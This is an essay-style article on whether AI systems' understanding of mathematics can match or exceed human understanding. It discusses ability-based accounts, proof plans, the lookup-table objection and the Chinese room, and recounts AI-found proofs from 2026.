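# Whether an AI System's Understanding of Mathematics Can Be Better or More Important Than Human Understanding

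## What mathematical understanding is, and what AI can now do in mathematics

Mathematical understanding is what a person or a system has beyond knowing that a mathematical statement is true. Someone who understands a theorem can usually see why it holds, use it where it applies and extend it a little. Philosophers and teachers have long discussed how people acquire this understanding. The discussion widened in 2026, when artificial intelligence (AI) systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, in some cases in a form that nobody could yet explain. These proofs raise the questions of whether AI systems understand mathematics, whether they understand it better than mathematicians do, and whether their understanding is now more important. Answering one of these questions settles little about the others.

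Whether an AI system understands mathematics depends partly on facts about the system and partly on what "understand" means. People don't say a pocket calculator understands arithmetic, even though it gives right answers, but they readily say a student understands mathematics if she gives right answers to hard enough problems. They disagree about what separates the two cases, so they also disagree about whether a machine that proves new theorems is more like the calculator or the student.

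People often compare how well different people understand mathematics. In *Mathematical Understanding*, the logician and philosopher Jeremy Avigad (2026) describes a well-known study by Liping Ma, who interviewed Chinese and American schoolteachers and concluded that the Chinese teachers understood elementary mathematics more deeply and flexibly. Ma was comparing people who do much the same things with the same material. It is less clear that an AI system's understanding can be ranked against a person's on a single scale, because one of them might prove more but explain less.

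Whether an AI system's understanding of mathematics could matter more than a human's depends on whom it matters to and what it is for. A teacher understands fractions better than her pupil does, but the pupil's understanding is what matters when the pupil sits an exam. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects that if human mathematicians came to understand the ideas in the latest AI proofs, they would do many new things with them, some of practical use. He counts this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless one is happy to leave the understanding and applying to AI as well. That exception shows that, on this argument, human understanding has only instrumental value (value as a means to something else), which would shrink if another means worked as well. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician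 Kit Yates (2026) instead compares mathematics to art and retells the story of Euclid giving three coins to a student who had asked what he would gain from his lessons. On that view, mathematical knowledge has final value (value for its own sake), so a more useful machine would not make it redundant.

### Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding it

Philosophers have traditionally treated a proof as a way of establishing that a theorem is true. Avigad points out that this does not explain why mathematicians keep publishing new proofs of theorems they already know. They must get something else from the new proofs, and he first roughly defines understanding as whatever that is. He later argues that understanding consists of abilities, but his opening example does not depend on that theory.

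The Greek mathematician Diophantus noticed that 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and that their product is again a sum of two squares, in two different ways: 5 × 13 = 65 = 8² + 1² = 7² + 4². The pattern is general. Whenever each of two numbers is the sum of two whole-number squares, so is their product. Suppose the numbers are x = a² + b² and y = c² + d². Then

xy = (a² + b²)(c² + d²)

= a²c² + b²d² + a²d² + b²c²

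= (a²c² − 2abcd + b²d²) + (a²d² + 2abcd + b²c²)

= (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Anyone who remembers school algebra can check this in a minute, and then they know the theorem. But the third line is odd. Why take away 2abcd and put it straight back? It works, and that is all the reader learns. Nothing in the calculation suggests how anyone thought of it, or why squares should behave this way when cubes do not. (The number 2 is 1³ + 1³, but 2 × 2 = 4 is not a sum of two whole-number cubes.)

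The other proof takes a detour through the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is a square root of −1. In this system −1 has a second square root, −i, and as far as arithmetic goes the two are interchangeable: swap i for −i everywhere in a correct calculation and it stays correct. Write α′ for what a number α = a + bi becomes after the swap, namely a − bi, which mathematicians call its conjugate. Because the swap preserves calculations, the conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates: (αβ)′ = α′β′. Now define the norm of α as α times its conjugate. Multiplying out gives

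N(α) = (a + bi)(a − bi) = a² + b².

So the sums of two squares are exactly the norms of Gaussian integers. Norms also multiply, since

N(αβ) = αβ · α′β′ = αα′ · ββ′ = N(α)N(β).

The proof now takes one line. If x = N(α) and y = N(β), then xy = N(αβ), which is a sum of two squares.

Both arguments prove the same fact, and the first is shorter for a reader starting from nothing, but the second shows where the formula came from. The product of a + bi and c + di is (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, so the two squares at the end of the algebraic proof are the squares of the two parts of this product, and the puzzling 2abcd comes from squaring them. The second argument also explains why 65 can be written in two ways. The number 13 is the norm of both 3 + 2i and its conjugate 3 − 2i. Multiplying 2 + i by the first gives 4 + 7i, and multiplying it by the second gives 8 − i, which correspond to Diophantus's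 two sums, 4² + 7² and 8² + 1². With a square root of −2 in place of i, the same argument proves that numbers of the form a² + 2b² have products of that form. Avigad notes that enlarging the whole numbers and studying the symmetries of the larger system is fundamental to number theory today.

After the second proof, a reader can predict the two sums for 65 and prove the next theorem, so the proofs differ in what they enable a reader to do, not only in how they feel. What a proof conveys also depends on what the reader already knows, which will matter when one of the readers is a machine. For example, a reader who has never met i will get more from the school algebra. The philosopher Mark Steiner called proofs like the second explanatory because they show why a theorem is true as well as that it is true. Avigad thinks explanation is only part of the account, since mathematicians also praise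 proofs for simplicity, generality and depth, and at least some of those virtues bear on understanding too.

Understanding a proof also takes more than checking it. Mathematicians often verify an argument line by line and still feel that they have not fully understood it. Henri Poincaré, in a passage that Avigad quotes, wrote that for almost everyone, understanding a proof means not only checking that each step obeys the rules but also knowing why the steps come "in one order rather than in another". If the steps seem arbitrary, he said, readers do not feel that they have understood the proof. The unannounced 2abcd is a small example of such a step. More recently, the philosophers Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris have argued that understanding a proof requires seeing it as carrying out a rational plan and being able to reconstruct how someone following that plan would arrive at the proof.

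### Proofs, proof assistants and language models

An informal, or everyday, proof is an argument, in ordinary language and symbols, that a statement follows from things mathematicians already accept. Its author writes for other experts and skips what they can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, written in a logical language and justified by a stated rule. On what Avigad calls the standard view, an informal proof is correct if and only if it gives good grounds for thinking that a formal one exists. But formal proofs can be enormously long, a single error ruins them, and many writers have observed that they do not convey the understanding that informal proofs do.

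A proof assistant is a program that checks formal proofs mechanically. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura launched in 2013, together with Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that volunteers have translated into Lean's language. The mathematical physicist Yang-Hui He (2026) writes in *Calabi-Yau at 50* that a theorem is correct once its Lean code states the problem faithfully and compiles, which means that the program accepts every line. A small trusted component called the kernel makes the final check of each proof. Kernels can have bugs, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them. To guard against bugs, people usually run the same proof through several checkers written by different programmers. The Lean developer Joachim Breitner (2026) describes in *Riemann con leche* how he added another checker, which itself comes with a formal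 proof of its reliability.

When a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in Lean in November 2026, volunteers certified it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out their grounds. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem proved was the one stated, and several checkers had accepted the proof. Those are excellent grounds for knowing that the hypothesis is true, but they don't require anyone to be able to say why it is true. The certificate ends by looking forward to work that will explain the new ideas. Poincaré's distinction has thus become a practical division of labour, in which a machine can examine every step but the work of explaining why the theorem is true remains to be done.

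The systems that find the proofs are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, which its developers first train to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. Models with only that training were unreliable at arithmetic. Yang-Hui He lists several changes since then. Developers now train models further on problems whose answers a program can check, so a proof earns a reward only if it compiles in Lean, however plausible it looks. They also let models hand calculations to other software, give them far more computing time per question, and run many copies together, some proposing arguments and others looking for errors. The mathematician Christina Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, likens the result to a research team, since the system draws on the published literature, picks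 a strategy, breaks the problem into smaller claims and abandons dead ends. She stresses that nobody can solve such problems by brute calculation. An observer cannot tell from any of this whether the system understands the mathematics. Whatever the network has learned is spread across its numbers, with no written list of the rules it uses, and Avigad considers such rules impossible to describe explicitly.

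### What AI systems had proved by December 2026

In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. A year later AI systems were settling famous research problems. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. By Yang-Hui He's account, it used methods from algebraic number theory that specialists in such problems did not usually use. Over the summer Anthropic's Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions and settled a question some eighty years old by showing that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. In September OpenAI's newest model solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In October the Exponential Time Hypothesis,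 a standard assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, was refuted. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, that the prime numbers never stray too far from their expected distribution, was perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics. Three days later, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved Valiant's conjecture from the late 1970s. The conjecture is that no method built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an n × n table of numbers in a number of steps that grows only as a power of n, although such methods exist for a closely related quantity, the determinant.

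On 6 October OpenAI published papers on 372 open problems across most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model. Of the 372 it published, OpenAI listed 63 per cent as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases, and 42 per cent came with complete Lean proofs. By the time they wrote, a few days later, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which they consider normal at the frontier of the subject. They estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 of computing. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, so in those cases no human collaborator supplied ideas along the way. Pagel counted how many of the famous problems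 on Wikipedia's list had been solved in each year since 2015. She found about three a year until 2025, none of them solved with AI, and thirteen in 2026, all solved with AI. Her count is rough, since it includes three problems that were not yet on the list, but no plausible correction would remove a jump of that size.

Since AI systems can prove hard theorems, doubts about their understanding have to rest on something else, such as the choice of problems. Yang-Hui He observes that mathematicians who cared about the questions were behind nearly all of the summer's striking results. He and his colleagues had earlier proposed a test for AI discovery. To pass, a system must produce, without human steering, a conjecture that is clear enough to state and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on. In November 2026 he judged that no major conjecture had yet passed, but he does not treat this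 as a permanent limit. He reasons that solving open problems already takes creativity, and he sees no reason why that creativity could not lead to founding new fields.

Another candidate is the state of the proofs. The October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems it is infeasible to do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years, and Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* includes her messages from the evening she first read OpenAI's. A Lean certificate left little doubt that the theorem was true, but much of the paper made no sense to her, the citations were often irrelevant, and the central construction was a bizarre recursive code unlike those that specialists knew. She still thought there might be a proof using a more natural code. Aaronson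 wrote the next day that almost no human being had understood any of the 372 results, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised better exposition in future releases. Moshkovitz did make some headway by asking Astra, an OpenAI model, for reasonable versions of two basic guarantees about one component of the proof. Astra produced them by combining claims from all over the paper.

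## The view that understanding is ability, which machines can have

When Moshkovitz asked Astra for reasonable versions of two guarantees in the Unique Games proof, Astra did what a colleague who understood the proof might have done. Whether that means Astra understood some of the proof depends on what understanding is. On the ability account, understanding some mathematics means having the abilities needed to reason with it. This definition doesn't mention brains or people, so a machine could qualify. Avigad has been developing the account for two decades, since before the recent successes of AI, mostly to make sense of how mathematicians, teachers and historians talk about understanding.

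### Avigad's argument

If a teacher says that a student understands complex analysis and a colleague asks what she means, she will probably describe the problems the student can solve, the kinds of reasoning he can carry out and the theorems he can state and apply. Historians of mathematics talk in much the same way. Number theorists say that Riemann's work on the zeta function made it possible for Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin to prove the prime number theorem in 1896. The proof was always logically possible, but Riemann's work changed what mathematicians were able to do.

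Avigad concludes that understanding consists of the abilities people mention in such cases. He contrasts these abilities with knowledge, which at any given moment is a stock of definitions, theorems and proofs. Reasoning is a process in which each step introduces an object, recalls a fact or draws a conclusion, and there are usually far more possible next steps than anyone could try. A person could have all the knowledge and still make no progress without the understanding needed to choose among those steps.

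Concepts get the same treatment. A group, in mathematics, is a collection of things together with a way of combining any two of them to get a third. The grouping of a longer combination must not matter, one element must leave the others unchanged, and every element must have another that undoes it. The quarter turns of a square are an example. A student can recite this definition without understanding the concept, and looking at more and more groups will not be enough to give her that understanding. Avigad proposes that when people say someone understands the concept of a group, they have a bundle of abilities in mind. With examples filled in, the bundle looks something like this:

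- Stating the definition.
- Recognising groups and coming up with new ones. The whole numbers, including the negative ones, form a group under addition. They don't form one under multiplication, because no whole number undoes multiplying by 2.
- Telling different kinds of group apart. The order in which you add two numbers makes no difference, but turning a square and then flipping it gives a different result from flipping it and then turning it.
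- Applying theorems about groups. In a group of n elements, combining n copies of any element always gives the element that changes nothing. The numbers 1 to 6 form a group if you multiply them and keep only the remainder after dividing by 7. So 2⁶ must leave a remainder of 1, and it does, since 64 = 9 × 7 + 1.

Avigad's list ends with "and so on". He accepts that the bundle of abilities is vague and varies with context, since a lecturer expects less of a first-year student who "understands groups" than of a specialist. He sees this as a strength of the theory, because everyday talk about concepts is vague in the same way.

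The last example also shows why Avigad prefers to speak of abilities rather than procedures. The important step is seeing that a fact about remainders is an instance of a fact about groups. One person might see this by remembering a similar problem and another by going through the definition, but for both, understanding is being able to see it. Some abilities depend on others, as adding long numbers depends on being able to add single digits and keep track of their places, so Avigad compares abilities to computer routines that call smaller routines.

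Avigad then claims, most importantly for machines, that a theory of mathematical understanding can set aside how people, programs or communities come to have the abilities. His work on Euclid illustrates this. Euclid proves that if you extend a side of a triangle, the outside angle is larger than either of the two inside angles opposite it. At one point in the proof, the reader has to see from the diagram that one angle lies inside another and is therefore smaller. Euclid cites no axiom for this. Avigad, Edward Dean and John Mumma worked out which inferences of this kind Euclid's practice allows. Roughly, a reader may rely on the diagram for facts such as which side of a line a point falls on, but not for exact lengths or angles. Their analysis describes what a competent reader of Euclid can do. How human vision and memory make this possible is a separate question for psychologists, and how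 to train a neural network to do it is one for engineers. If a network learned to read Euclid this way, then on Avigad's view it would have that piece of geometrical understanding.

### Understanding a proof and understanding why

In 2008 Avigad listed eleven abilities that people commonly mean when they say that someone understands a proof. Hamami and Morris (2024), in *Understanding in mathematics*, reprint the list and test their own account against it. The proof about sums of two squares that uses Gaussian integers illustrates several of these abilities. Someone who understands it can outline it in a sentence by saying that sums of two squares are norms and that norms multiply. She can say which step contains the idea and which steps are routine. She can rewrite the argument without Gaussian integers, which gives the school algebra version. She can say what goes wrong if one of the assumptions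 is missing (5 is a sum of two squares but 3 is not, and neither is 15), and she can generalise the proof to numbers of the form a² + 2b². Other abilities on the list include answering a sceptic who doubts a step and "motivating" the proof, which means explaining why its steps are natural.

According to Hamami and Morris, the proof's plan connects the items on this list. They first set out this notion in *Plans and Planning in Mathematical Proofs* (2020), and they borrow the idea of a plan from Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action. Someone who intends to build a house turns that intention into more specific ones, such as digging the foundations, and turns those into more specific ones still. In a proof, each intention is to establish some statement from others. The proof's author breaks these intentions down until each can be carried out in a single inference, so the plan has the shape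 of a tree.

Their example is a proof that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n. If n is even, then n = 2k for some whole number k, and n² + 3n = 2(2k² + 3k). If n is odd, then n = 2k + 1, and n² + 3n = 2(2k² + 5k + 2). Both are even. The tree has the intention to prove the theorem at the top, then the intentions to prove it for even n, to prove it for odd n and to combine the two cases, and then the steps of the algebra.

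To understand the proof, a reader must recover the tree and be able to reproduce, by her own reasoning, the decisions that produced it. Here that means seeing why one would treat even and odd numbers separately, a standard approach to a claim about evenness. A reader who only checks the proof can skip this. She also follows the steps in a different order, because combining the two cases is the last inference in the written proof but belongs to the first decision in the plan.

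Hamami and Morris would therefore measure how well a reader understands a proof by the share of its plan that she has reconstructed, perhaps giving more weight to the harder decisions. They admit that setting the weights and thresholds would need empirical work that nobody has done.

Hamami and Morris wrote with human readers in mind. Their question about AI is whether people can understand proofs that language models write. They think people can, by reading such a proof as if a rational planner had produced it. They also point out that readers often come to understand a proof better than its author did. Some of Euler's and Gauss's arguments in number theory anticipated group theory, and later mathematicians could give reasons for the steps that Euler and Gauss could not have given. The same could happen with a machine's proof, so finding a proof does not show that a system understands it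 best.

The definition requires the agent reconstructing the plan to use its own practical reasoning, so someone who thinks that machines have no intentions may deny that a machine can do this. However, Hamami and Morris say that their account is compatible with Avigad's, because reconstructing a plan itself takes abilities, chiefly the ability to reason about what to do next. A defender of the ability account can therefore test a machine for that ability, for example by showing it the first half of an unfamiliar proof and asking what it would try next and why.

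The philosopher Alison Hills gives a similar account of understanding why something is so, in mathematics or elsewhere. She argues that it takes more than correctly believing that p because q. You must have the relationship between p and q under your control, so that you can explain it, infer p from q and do the same in similar cases. Suppose a pupil has heard that 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways because 13 is the norm of both 3 + 2i and 3 − 2i. He may believe this and repeat it word for word, but if he understands why it is true, he can also deal with 85, which is 5 × 17. Since 17 is the norm of both 4 + i and 4 − i, he can multiply each by 2 + i to get 7 + 6i and 9 + 2i, so 85 = 7² + 6² = 9² + 2². Hills's condition is useful for assessing machines because it separates reciting an explanation, which a language model may do from memory, from being able to use it on a case that is new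 to the model.

### The "artificial mathematician" objection

In 2017, theorem-proving programs still produced little that mathematicians cared about. Many people thought this was because computers do not understand mathematics and never could. *The “Artificial Mathematician” Objection* (Delarivière and Van Kerkhove, 2017) responds to this view, partly through a comic dialogue in which a computer asks an "Ideal Mathematician" to let it join the profession.

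The mathematician first complains that computers make errors and that their proofs can be too long for anyone to survey. But human authors and referees make errors too, and some human proofs are so hard that hardly anyone can follow them. So she appeals to understanding instead, which she says requires the right mental model. A passing philosopher asks how she would find out whether a job candidate had one, and she admits that she would ask questions. He then asks her to imagine someone who has the right mental representation of a proof but no mathematical ability. She doubts that such a person could exist. He replies that she should then also doubt the claim that someone with all of a mathematician's abilities lacks understanding because they lack the right representation.

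The first case suggests that the abilities are necessary for understanding, while the second would require them to be sufficient. The usual signs of a thing are not always reliable, since a person can have the measles virus without spots, or spots without the virus. The mathematician makes a version of this complaint when she accuses the philosopher of confusing "symptom with trait".

Delarivière and Van Kerkhove define understanding a piece of mathematics as having the abilities that "mathematical practice deems appropriate and valuable" for it. They argue that a definition in terms of brain states or mental images would pick out something that is hard to observe or even specify, and that has no evident value to mathematics apart from the competence it brings. They also warn of chauvinism. If understanding depends on what someone is made of, people can deny it to any group by pointing to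 some difference in make-up, without saying why the difference matters.

This is a good argument against a critic who won't say what the machine is missing, but it has less force against one who names something specific, such as consciousness. The point about observation has also weakened since 2017, because researchers can now examine some of what goes on inside a neural network.

The dialogue also considers a more technical version of the objection. Mathematicians think informally, using hunches, loose analogies and a sense of which leads are worth following, whereas a computer follows exact rules. According to the objection, automating mathematical thinking would require formalising it, which would remove whatever made it work.

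Delarivière and Van Kerkhove reply that automating something does not require formalising it. They compare mathematical thought to clouds, which may be too ill-defined to have exact laws, although the molecules that make them up do have them. A program that modelled the molecules closely enough would produce clouds, even if none of its rules were about clouds. In the same way, a computer's exact rules might apply to small events far below the level of thoughts, and informal reasoning might emerge from them. They expect that a successful system would have to resemble the brain at some level of abstraction, without simulating one. They claim only that nobody has shown an artificial mathematician to be impossible.

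That modest claim has held up well, since a language model's exact rules apply only to the numbers in its network. Avigad also mentions an early study in which researchers trained a model to write formal proofs in Lean, and it did better when they had first trained it on a large body of informal text from the internet. This evidence removes the premise that informal reasoning is out of a computer's reach, though it doesn't show that such models understand mathematics.

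In the epilogue to the dialogue, the computer finds a beautiful proof, and the Ideal Mathematician wonders whether to congratulate its programmer instead. The computer replies that its programmer never put the proof into it, and that she had tried to prove the theorem herself and failed. If credit always went to whoever supplied the starting point, Giuseppe Peano would deserve the credit for everything that anyone has derived from his axioms for arithmetic.

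### Which abilities count

If understanding is ability, then a system with more of the relevant abilities understands more. Chen, Grimm and colleagues write in *Machine understanding* (2026), a review by philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists, that on ability-based accounts, deeper understanding means better or broader performance. The comparison is simple when one party can do everything the other can and more, but much harder when each can do things the other can't, because someone then has to weigh one ability against another.

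Even the simple case depends on which abilities are relevant. Avigad counts being able to discover a proof, and others like it, as part of understanding it, so the theorems of 2026 are strong evidence that AI systems have some of the abilities he means. But most of his eleven abilities concern what someone can do with a proof once it exists, and the evidence for those is more mixed, as Moshkovitz found with the Unique Games proof. A bad paper doesn't show that the system was unable to write a good one, just as a mathematician's terse paper doesn't show that she couldn't explain it in conversation. To find out, someone has to ask the system for an explanation and see whether it helps.

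Hamami and Morris would shorten Avigad's list of eleven abilities. They think only five concern a proof's plan, including outlining it, motivating it and picking out its key points. They assign two others to checking proofs and four to general mathematical proficiency. A machine's advantage may be greatest in checking and calculation, which Avigad counts towards understanding a proof but Hamami and Morris mostly do not.

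Avigad's account of reasoning also includes posing questions, since mathematicians look for patterns and make conjectures. AI systems already do this in a limited way. Google DeepMind trained its AlphaProof system by having one model make up problems while another learned to solve them, and a system stuck on a hard problem often does better if it first guesses at easier versions and solves those. These conjectures serve a goal someone else has set. Yang-Hui He and his colleagues designed their test to detect a different ability, that of proposing questions mathematicians would want to spend years on.

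Judgement also belongs on the list. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove describe a geometry program by Herbert Gelernter that proved that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. The program compared the triangle ABC with its mirror image, ACB, and found them congruent. The proof is elegant and far shorter than the usual one, but the program had no way to recognise its elegance, which played no part in the search. A person who found the same proof and saw that it was worth keeping would have had an ability that the program lacked.

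On their definition, what goes on the list depends on mathematical practice, so at present human mathematicians decide, and the list can change. If a system could consider a million-line argument all at once and identify which parts depended on which, that ability would not match anything on Avigad's list very closely, but mathematicians might come to value it and add it. Until then, a comparison based on today's list could leave out some of what a machine does well.

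How well a system understands mathematics also depends on what counts as the system. Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained model alone from a model with tools such as the internet, and both from a group of models or people working together. A language model that can run the proof assistant Lean has abilities that the model alone lacks, and a team of copies may have still more. People's abilities also depend on tools and on other people. Few mathematicians would agree to an assessment of their understanding without pencil and paper, and most depend on theorems that they have never checked. Comparing a mathematician with a notebook to a thousand copies of a model with a proof assistant may be useful for deciding whom to hire, but it won't settle how well one copy understands a theorem.

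### The lookup-table objection

A hypothetical system has a gigantic table that pairs every mathematical question anyone could type with an excellent answer. When asked to prove a theorem, motivate the proof or suggest a generalisation, it looks up the question and prints the answer. Judged by its answers alone, it has every ability on Avigad's list, yet it seems to understand nothing. Chen and colleagues trace the idea to the philosopher Ned Block, who suggested that a system relying on lookup tables could mimic intelligence while lacking understanding. If that is right, understanding seems to involve more than abilities.

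Chen and colleagues compare two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One, LOOK-UP, stores a list of past measurements. The other, EQUATION, calculates the distance d from the time t with Newton's formula d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula ignores air resistance, so on one test EQUATION gets 76 per cent right and LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent. Someone who equates understanding with test scores has to say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better.

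The ability account does not imply this, because a test score is only evidence of an ability. Being able to predict how far things fall includes predicting it for times that are not on the list, and for those EQUATION gives a reasonable answer while LOOK-UP gives none. This is why Hills asks for success in similar cases, and why teachers change the numbers in exam questions.

The reply works less well against the gigantic table, which has no gaps to find among questions of ordinary length. Nobody could build such a table, though. With 100 symbols to choose from, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible strings of 1,000 characters, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those strings are gibberish, but there would still be far too many meaningful questions to store. So a machine of practical size that can answer new questions across mathematics must be doing something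 other than looking up whole answers. But this doesn't answer the philosophical objection, which requires only that the table be conceivable.

To answer that, the ability account has to explain how abilities are organised, as Avigad's already does. He says that a good account of abilities should explain behaviour by showing how some abilities make use of others, and he denies that he is describing mere outward behaviour. The table is only a very long list of sums and has no such structure. Erasing its entry for 37 + 48 leaves its answer to 38 + 48 unchanged, because the entries are independent. A child who forgets how to carry will get both sums wrong, because her ability to add draws on smaller abilities. By this standard the table lacks the abilities that its answers suggest, so it is not a counterexample to the view that understanding is ability.

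If, as this reply implies, two systems can give the same answers but differ in understanding, an examiner can't rely on answers alone. The ability account then moves closer to what Chen and colleagues call model-based accounts, on which understanding depends on a system's internal representations and processes. They leave open whether the two kinds of account agree in practice. Avigad can still say that neurons and silicon chips are equally good if the abilities fit together in the right way, but he can't ignore the inside of the system altogether. This concession seems worth making, since the alternative is to say that the table understands mathematics. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove, who define understanding by function rather than constitution, would probably need to make the same concession. Their remark about Gelernter's program suggests that they would be willing to, because they cared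 about what played a part in its search as well as the proof it found.

Understanding still requires abilities. Chen and colleagues describe a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who often misapplies it. Few people would say that he understands the law, even if his brain's encoding of it is well organised.

Language models raise a milder, practical version of the worry about the table. Developers train them on a large part of all written mathematics, and Chen and colleagues note that even the best models do too well on familiar tests and struggle when the questions change slightly. High marks on old problems are therefore weak evidence of understanding. A proof of a theorem that no one had been able to prove is much better evidence, because the model could not have stored a copy of it. But the ability that produced it could still be narrower, or more oddly put together,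 than the same proof would suggest in a person.

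## The view that AI systems do not understand mathematics

Some philosophers would deny that a machine understands any mathematics, even if it had every ability on Avigad's list and the abilities fitted together as they do in a person. Some say that a computer only follows rules for handling symbols, without knowing what they mean. Others say that understanding requires consciousness, or that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no algorithm can match human insight. A more recent argument starts from the possibility that a language model has learned concepts slightly different from ours. A good reply to one of these arguments usually does not answer the others.

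### The Chinese room

In the late 1970s some AI researchers claimed that their programs understood stories. Roger Schank's group at Yale had a program that could answer questions about stories set in restaurants, even when the story didn't state the answer. If a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying, a reader can tell that he didn't eat it, and the program could draw similar conclusions.

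The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, replied with a thought experiment. He imagines sitting in a locked room, knowing no Chinese, with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules let him identify the symbols by their shapes alone and tell him which ones to hand back in response to those he receives. Unknown to him, the people outside are sending him stories and questions, and the symbols he returns are answers. With good enough rules, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand the stories either. He adds that its understanding is "zero", rather than partial like his understanding of German.

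He later gave a more general argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out in three premises:

1. Programs are purely formal. They operate on symbols by their shape, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents, so that a thought is about something.
3. Operating on symbols by their shape is not enough to give them a meaning.

Running a program is therefore not enough to have a mind, and so not enough to understand. The Chinese room is the evidence for the premise about meaning.

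The most common objection is that the man is only one part of the room, like a computer's processor, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and notes. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and walk outside. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would have no idea what the Chinese word for hamburger means.

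This answer does not refute a better version of the objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the virtual mind reply. Suppose someone asks the room, in Chinese, how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The philosopher David Cole pointed out that the program and its data would determine the replies, which would express none of Searle's memories or opinions. So if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to a mind distinct from Searle's, even when all the processing takes place in his head. His ignorance of Chinese is therefore not evidence for or against that understanding.

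Searle had already considered something like it. He thought it absurd that a second subsystem in his head could understand Chinese when its only information was that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He also complained that his critics assume there is understanding because the answers are good, when whether there is understanding is the point in dispute. That complaint is fair, but it also applies to Searle, because he needs the premise that handling symbols can't produce understanding anywhere in the system. His story about the man supports only the claim that it doesn't produce understanding in the man.

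David Chalmers shows the gap in this argument with a parody: recipes are only text, and text isn't enough for crumbliness, so following a recipe can't produce a crumbly cake. The mistake is to treat carrying out the instructions as if it were just more text. A running program is a physical process with causes and effects, like a brain, and someone who examined the brain's chemistry closely wouldn't find any meanings there either.

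Trusting intuition about so strange a case is also risky. To imitate a language model with a hundred billion numbers in its network, the man would have to do roughly a hundred billion multiplications for each word or part of a word. At one multiplication a second, that would take him over three thousand years. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared the room argument to that of someone who waves a magnet in the dark, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce such waves, but they oscillate too slowly to be visible.

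None of this shows that the room understands Chinese. Settling that question requires a theory of what gives symbols their meaning, and mathematical symbols may get their meaning differently from words about hamburgers.

### Whether the argument is weaker for mathematics

According to one family of theories, a word or thought gets its meaning from causal contact with the things it is about. A person's concept of a kiwi is about kiwis because kiwis helped to produce it, either directly or through other people. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the Harvard philosopher Cheryl Chen similarly thinks that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT isn't. She points out that when someone says "It's raining", we assume they have felt rain on their skin.

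If understanding a word always took causal contact with what it stands for, mathematicians wouldn't understand much of their own subject, because nobody has seen or touched the number 7 or a six-dimensional sphere. A machine that has only read about six-dimensional spheres is in about the same position as a geometer, who has never seen one either.

The main rival theories say that a thought gets its content from its connections to other thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a computer state that represents kiwis because it is linked to states for "bird" and "flightless". This account seems to leave out the kiwis themselves. It is less clear what it leaves out for mathematical words, since much of what there is to know about a group, for example, follows from the definition.

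A mathematical version of the room makes the difference easier to see. Suppose the man has some meaningless marks and some rules for combining two marks to get a third. The rules are those of a group, though he has never heard of groups. He notices that combining any mark with e leaves that mark unchanged, and he wonders whether some other mark, f, could do the same. He sees that it couldn't. Combining e with f must give f, because e changes nothing, and it must also give e, because f changes nothing. So e and f are the same mark.

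He has now proved that a group has only one element that changes nothing. He doesn't know whether his marks stand for turns of a square or for whole numbers, but the proof covers both. He seems to understand a little group theory. He could not have learned what a hamburger is in the same way, however many patterns he noticed in Chinese script.

A defender of the original argument can point out that this man worked out the proof himself, and that he would have understood nothing if he had only followed a program that printed it. That is true, but it is no longer clear what the whole system must lack. With hamburgers, it could lack contact with hamburgers, but in group theory it would have to lack the connections between mathematical ideas. Whether a program has those connections depends on how it is organised. Researchers can investigate that question, but a story about a man in a room can't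 settle it.

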